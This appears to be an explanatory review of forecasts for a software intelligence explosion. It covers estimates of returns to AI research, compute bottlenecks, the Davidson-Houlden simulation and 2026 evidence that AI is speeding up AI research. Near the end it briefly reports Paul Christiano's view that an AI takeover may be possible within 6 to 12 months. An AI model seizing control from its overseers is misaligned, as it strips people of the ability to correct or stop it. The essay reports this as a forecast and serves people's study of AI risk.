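| Efficiency growth per year | r if research produced all of it | r if research produced half | Share from larger training runs that would bring r down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
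| 2x | 0.76 | 0.38 | Already below 1 |
| 3x | 1.2 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 10x | 2.5 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 50x | 4.3 | 2.1 | 77% |

Forethought's earlier calculation from Gundlach's results suggested that about half of the progress since 2017, measured in orders of magnitude, depended on larger training runs. If so, the threshold rises from 2.5x a year to about 6x, which is still within the working range. A high measured rate could exceed the threshold even after a larger correction, but it may also require a larger correction. If efficiency grew 10x a year partly because training runs were growing so fast, the share of that growth that depended on larger runs is probably higher than it would be at 3x.

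Fixed hardware could also make new methods harder to discover. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Eth and Davidson raise the related concern that automated researchers limited to one scale would use up the easy improvements sooner, because each past increase in scale gave researchers new easy improvements to look for.

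They reply that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also often predict how a large model will behave from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They add that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. It could also work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and software tools built around a model.

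The argument that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers have to test new methods on models nearly as large as the best ones, better algorithms won't increase the number of experiments, because developers will use the efficiency gains to make the best models more capable. The number will then depend only on how developers divide their chips between research and training.

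### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a company short of compute can make up for it with more or better thinking. When σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on which side of 1 it falls:

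- If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 after a reduction by compute's share of research input.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the requirement in the last case fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

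The middle case shows how much is at stake. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI gives computing power two thirds of the weight, so fixing it divides r by three. Applying this to the working range gives:

| Efficiency growth per year | r if labour easily replaces compute | Effective r if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3x | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50x | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The threshold rises from about 3x a year to about 30x. Eth and Davidson make a smaller adjustment for fixed hardware, roughly halving r. Dividing their first guess for r, 1 to 4, by three instead would give about 0.3 to 1.3.

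#### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, how far they shifted towards compute shows how well it substitutes for labour.

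The basic model gives a σ of 2.6, meaning that compute and labour are easy to substitute. A second model replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments (those close to the size of the best models) a company can run. Its σ is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because a unit of computing power got cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

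Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no good figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

The basic result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.5 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, which is below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They nonetheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second model gives a value near or below zero in every check, but all of those checks share the model's main weakness.

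A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large acceleration before compute became the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a version of the formula with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With equal weights on compute and labour, a σ of 0.89 would raise that limit to more than 300 times. Davidson also accepts a reader's argument that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, but thinks it is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

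Hardware might not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between research fields, and from higher economic output to research budgets. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. An r below 1 for software would therefore rule out only an explosion driven by software alone.

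### Why Anson Ho raised the rate but lowered the odds

In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho raised his estimate of algorithmic progress to 10x a year but concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought. He expects the higher rate to raise estimates of r "several-fold", though the steady-path formula gives only about a twofold increase if the old estimate used 3x a year. He also cautions that progress may have sped up only recently, in which case 10x shouldn't replace 3x for the whole period.

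However, he argues that essentially all existing models of an explosion ignore how larger training runs contribute to software progress. Some include compute for experiments, but he knows of none that treats growth in training compute as a source of efficiency gains. In the illustration above, moving from 3x to 10x raises r from 1.2 to 2.5, and attributing half the gain to larger training runs brings it back to about 1.3. The two corrections nearly cancel, so his conclusion requires a stronger bottleneck than this illustration assumes. He expects strong bottlenecks but calls the evidence for them shaky.

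Ho doesn't think they rule out an explosion. Researchers might find a method that greatly improves a model without more training compute, or many smaller ones that add up. He suspects that this is hard, because otherwise people would probably have done it already. But he can't rule out that a huge number of very capable AI researchers would succeed where people haven't. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

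Better data may offer another way around the bottleneck. If much of the recent progress came from data, as Ho believes, AI systems might keep improving by building better training environments, without larger training runs. But he and Whitfill had earlier written that an explosion could be less likely if most progress turned out to come from data. The effect on the likelihood of an explosion depends on whether AI can produce the data itself. AI systems can already filter text, check answers and generate new problems, but if other parts of the work still need people, they will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

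### Would experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three kinds:

- varying the training data while holding the algorithms fixed, to find out how much progress comes from data
- giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, to see how much less they discover with less compute
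- testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones

The experiment with compute budgets would be the most useful for estimating σ, because it would remove the main problem with the company data, which is that computing power, staff and model size all grew together. Unlike testing methods at the largest scale, it also wouldn't need a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

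Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve all the uncertainty, partly because Jones's equation may be the wrong model for an explosion. Economists have tested such models in economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an explosion would multiply research input many times within a few years. The equation also has no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress at once. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that avoids this implication, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

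One reader of their proposal preferred to study the obstacles to automating research directly, such as how much data AI systems need and whether they can keep learning on the job. This would help show when AI could do all the research, as the condition on r assumes it can. The experiments on compute would still be needed, because even AI that can do every research task might have to wait for results. However, a trial with human researchers could show only how people cope with scarce compute, and the disagreement is largely about whether millions of AI researchers would cope better.

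## How fast and how large would a software intelligence explosion be?

If r is above 1, progress would speed up after AI takes over AI research, but that alone doesn't determine how fast progress would become or how far it would go. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The 60% figure barely changes across the paper's variants, but the 20% figure depends on a guess about how much software can still improve, and on a definition of a "year of progress" that changes with the rate of algorithmic progress.

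### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed, and no safety or legal checks slow the work.

Davidson and Houlden count any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers as one doubling of software. They assume that software had been doubling every three months by this measure. They put the doubling time of training efficiency at six months, but think a more capable AI is worth more than a second copy of the old one. Each run then goes through these steps:

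1. Automation multiplies the pace of software progress by an initial speed-up, f, compared with 2020 to 2024. The first doubling therefore takes 3/f months.
2. The next doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles.
3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.
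4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no improvement is left.

Every run draws four inputs independently:

| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (f) | 2x to 32x | 8x | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research at the start (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Efficiency gains left before the limit | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs | Uniform |
| Effect of more researchers in parallel (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

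With a log-uniform distribution, a speed-up of 2x to 4x is as likely as one of 16x to 32x, because both ranges span a factor of two. About 58% of the draws for r are above 1.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each produced half of recent AI progress. One year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress alone, or eight doublings.

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Progress speeds up for about 15 doublings, until r falls below 1, and peaks at almost 11 times the 2020 to 2024 pace. After a year, software has doubled about 35 times, which counts as 4.4 years of progress.

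#### Where the initial speed-up comes from

The range for the speed-up is based mostly on the opinions of AI researchers. Five of them directly estimated how much such automation would speed up AI progress, and their average answer was equivalent to a 10x speed-up for software. When they estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28x. Interviews for *AI 2027* about working with less compute implied 21x, and a simple formula for research output gave 15x.

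Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. For their median r of 1.2, they started from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 and made several adjustments based on judgement.

### The results and what drives them

The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress made | Within one year | Within four months |
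|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or 1,000 times as much effective compute. To illustrate six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It implies that a company could go from 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

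The next table shows how many years of progress fit into the fastest 12 months. It uses the simulation's rules and varies one input at a time, with the others at their medians.

| Input | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, 2x or 32x | 1.3 years | 6.7 years |
| r, 0.4 or 3.6 | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Limit, 6 or 16 OOMs away | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| p, 0.15 or 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

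The returns to research (r) matter most, followed by the initial speed-up. The limit has little effect at the median r because progress slows long before software reaches it. When r is 3.6, however, software reaches the limit within the year, so the limit alone determines how large the explosion is. Fitting ten years of progress into one therefore requires both high returns and a distant limit.

The paper's own variants fit this pattern. One starts the simulation before full automation and lets the speed-up build over five years. Starting earlier leaves more easy improvements to find, so Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and add 3 orders of magnitude to the distance. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

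Another variant accounts for the time needed to train each new system. When the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long to keep up, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six. The probabilities hardly change, at 57% and 19%.

Later work gives more weight to such delays. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop is pivotal but neglected. It also concludes that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that faster-than-exponential growth does not always lead to it.

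### How long is a year of progress?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 OOMs away, and convert this to years of progress by assuming that effective compute had been growing 10x a year, so that one OOM counts as one year. That growth rate is about right if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute 3.6x. If efficiency instead grows 10x a year, effective compute grows 36x, and the distance to the limit is only about 4 to 10 years of progress.

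| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years of progress in 6 to 16 OOMs | OOMs needed for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 7.2x | 7.0 to 18.7 | 8.6 |
| 3x | 10.8x | 5.8 to 15.5 | 10.3 |
| 10x | 36x | 3.9 to 10.3 | 15.6 |
| 50x | 180x | 2.7 to 7.1 | 22.6 |

Published figures for effective compute vary. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplies annual growth of 5x in training compute, 3x in training efficiency and 3x from post-training to get 45x growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, growth of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would take about 3.6 to 9.7 years.

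Ten OOMs of progress produce the same system whether a forecaster counts them as ten years or six, but the choice of unit changes the headline probabilities. At 36x a year, only about 4% of runs have enough room for ten years of progress, so the chance of getting that much within a year would fall from 18% to at most 4%.

Software would also reach its limit sooner if training efficiency had been growing faster before the explosion. An eightfold speed-up would at first produce 4.8 OOMs a year if efficiency had been doubling every six months, and 8 OOMs a year if it had been growing 10x a year.

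Faster past progress might also leave less to gain. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers will use about 10²⁸ FLOP to train the AI that automates research. If faster algorithmic progress let developers train it with 10²⁷ FLOP, that AI would be one order of magnitude closer to the limit. Faster past progress therefore suggests a quicker explosion that contains fewer years of progress.

### How well do we know the limit?

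Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit in two stages. They first compare the AI's 10²⁸ FLOP of training with about 10²⁴ FLOP for everything a person learns in a lifetime. The difference is 4 OOMs, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6. They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's:

| Source of improvement | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| More data than a person could take in during a lifetime | 10x to 100,000x |
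| Training only on relevant material | 3x to 10x |
| Better material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Going beyond the most able humans | 3x to 10x |
| A better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x to 10x |

Multiplying these together gives about 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range looked extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first stage gives a final range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

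One reader objected that the paper makes guesses look like measurements. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x, rather than 300x or 3 million, when the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. The reader also worried that people would see a long paper with growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation and assume that strong evidence supported its forecast.

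Davidson conceded much of this, agreeing that the figure for the learning algorithm was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the simulated range. But he pointed out that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions, so the objection gives no reason to expect a small one. He also defended the four-line simulation, saying that it shows what the assumptions imply and lets others change them. He added stronger warnings to the paper.

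The simulation's rules support his point about extreme outcomes only when returns are high. Moving the limit from 11 to 26 OOMs away raises the median run's fastest year from 4.4 to about 6.6 years of progress. With an r of 3.6, the same change raises the fastest year from 11 to about 25 years of progress. The 60% estimate for three years of progress therefore depends much less on the limit than the estimate for ten years. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm depends entirely on the limit, which leaves no run room for more than 16 years of progress.

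The limit could also be much closer than 6 OOMs if compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of algorithms that depend on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more compute. The evidence on scale dependence doesn't imply anything this strict, but a weaker version would still make an explosion smaller.

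Progress could also stall if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double. The economists expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts" that fade unless AI learns to improve the remaining part too.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

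AI hasn't yet automated all AI research, so nobody can measure the speed-up that the simulation assumes. The evidence from 2026 concerns partial automation, and most of it comes from the AI companies themselves.

The economists' calibration, from September 2026, suggests that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. That would have required research effort to rise 15% for each point on Epoch AI's capability index, but the estimated rise was about 9%. The estimate starts from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and compounds it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI.

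The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and it changes if efficiency grows faster than about 7x a year. The economists assume 3x a year. If efficiency grew 10x a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

But the fourfold figure is probably too high. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the feedback would sustain itself only if efficiency grew about 50x a year. However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise, and the economists think each point has added more to research than the last. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

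Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated in September that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If r is 1 in the economists' formula, a shortfall that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. Naam saw no sign that overall progress had sped up, though he accepted that he might be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

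#### Newer evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That may no longer be the company's view, because Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. This is a second-hand account of a company's claim about itself, so it deserves caution.

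METR's report on progress inside Anthropic is stronger evidence because METR is independent, but the report relies on data that outsiders can't check. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog that published Naam's essay, quotes the report's main findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

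The report measures progress with Anthropic's internal capability index, which can give a different result from Epoch AI's public one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that outside estimates put an earlier system, Claude Mythos Preview, on the existing trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, so he would watch it more closely because those skills matter most for automating research. But the difference could also mean that AI is accelerating at coding and not at most other work.

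*Quickly, There's No Time* singles out Paul Christiano among the forecasters who responded to METR's report. He expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

#### Use of AI is growing faster than its measured results

Several of the most striking numbers measure AI companies' use of AI, which may rise much faster than research progress. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress.

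In the same report, Anthropic also made a comparison closer to research itself, testing whether AI or human researchers chose better next steps in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This result is also self-reported.

METR has tested AI agents on the GPT-2 training contest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already made much faster, and the models made only small contributions. The test is narrow and started when few easy improvements remained, but an AI that takes over research would soon run short of easy improvements too.

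#### What this means for the assumed speed-up

If Anthropic's overall pace of progress has doubled, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range may be too low. They assume that software normally produces half of AI progress. If compute contributes as much as before, doubling overall progress requires software to improve three times as fast. In about 15% of their simulation's draws, they assume a smaller speed-up than that even after full automation.

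A threefold speed-up in software is still far below their median of 8x, and it may not last. It also doesn't simply add to the later explosion, because the improvements that developers find now won't be left for AI to find when it takes over the research.

Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 were more cautious about a large acceleration. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Davidson and Houlden's 57% assumes that AI has automated AI research, while the survey's figures also account for the chance that this won't happen by 2029. The forecasts are therefore compatible if full automation by 2029 is unlikely, but that is harder to assume now than it was in 2025.
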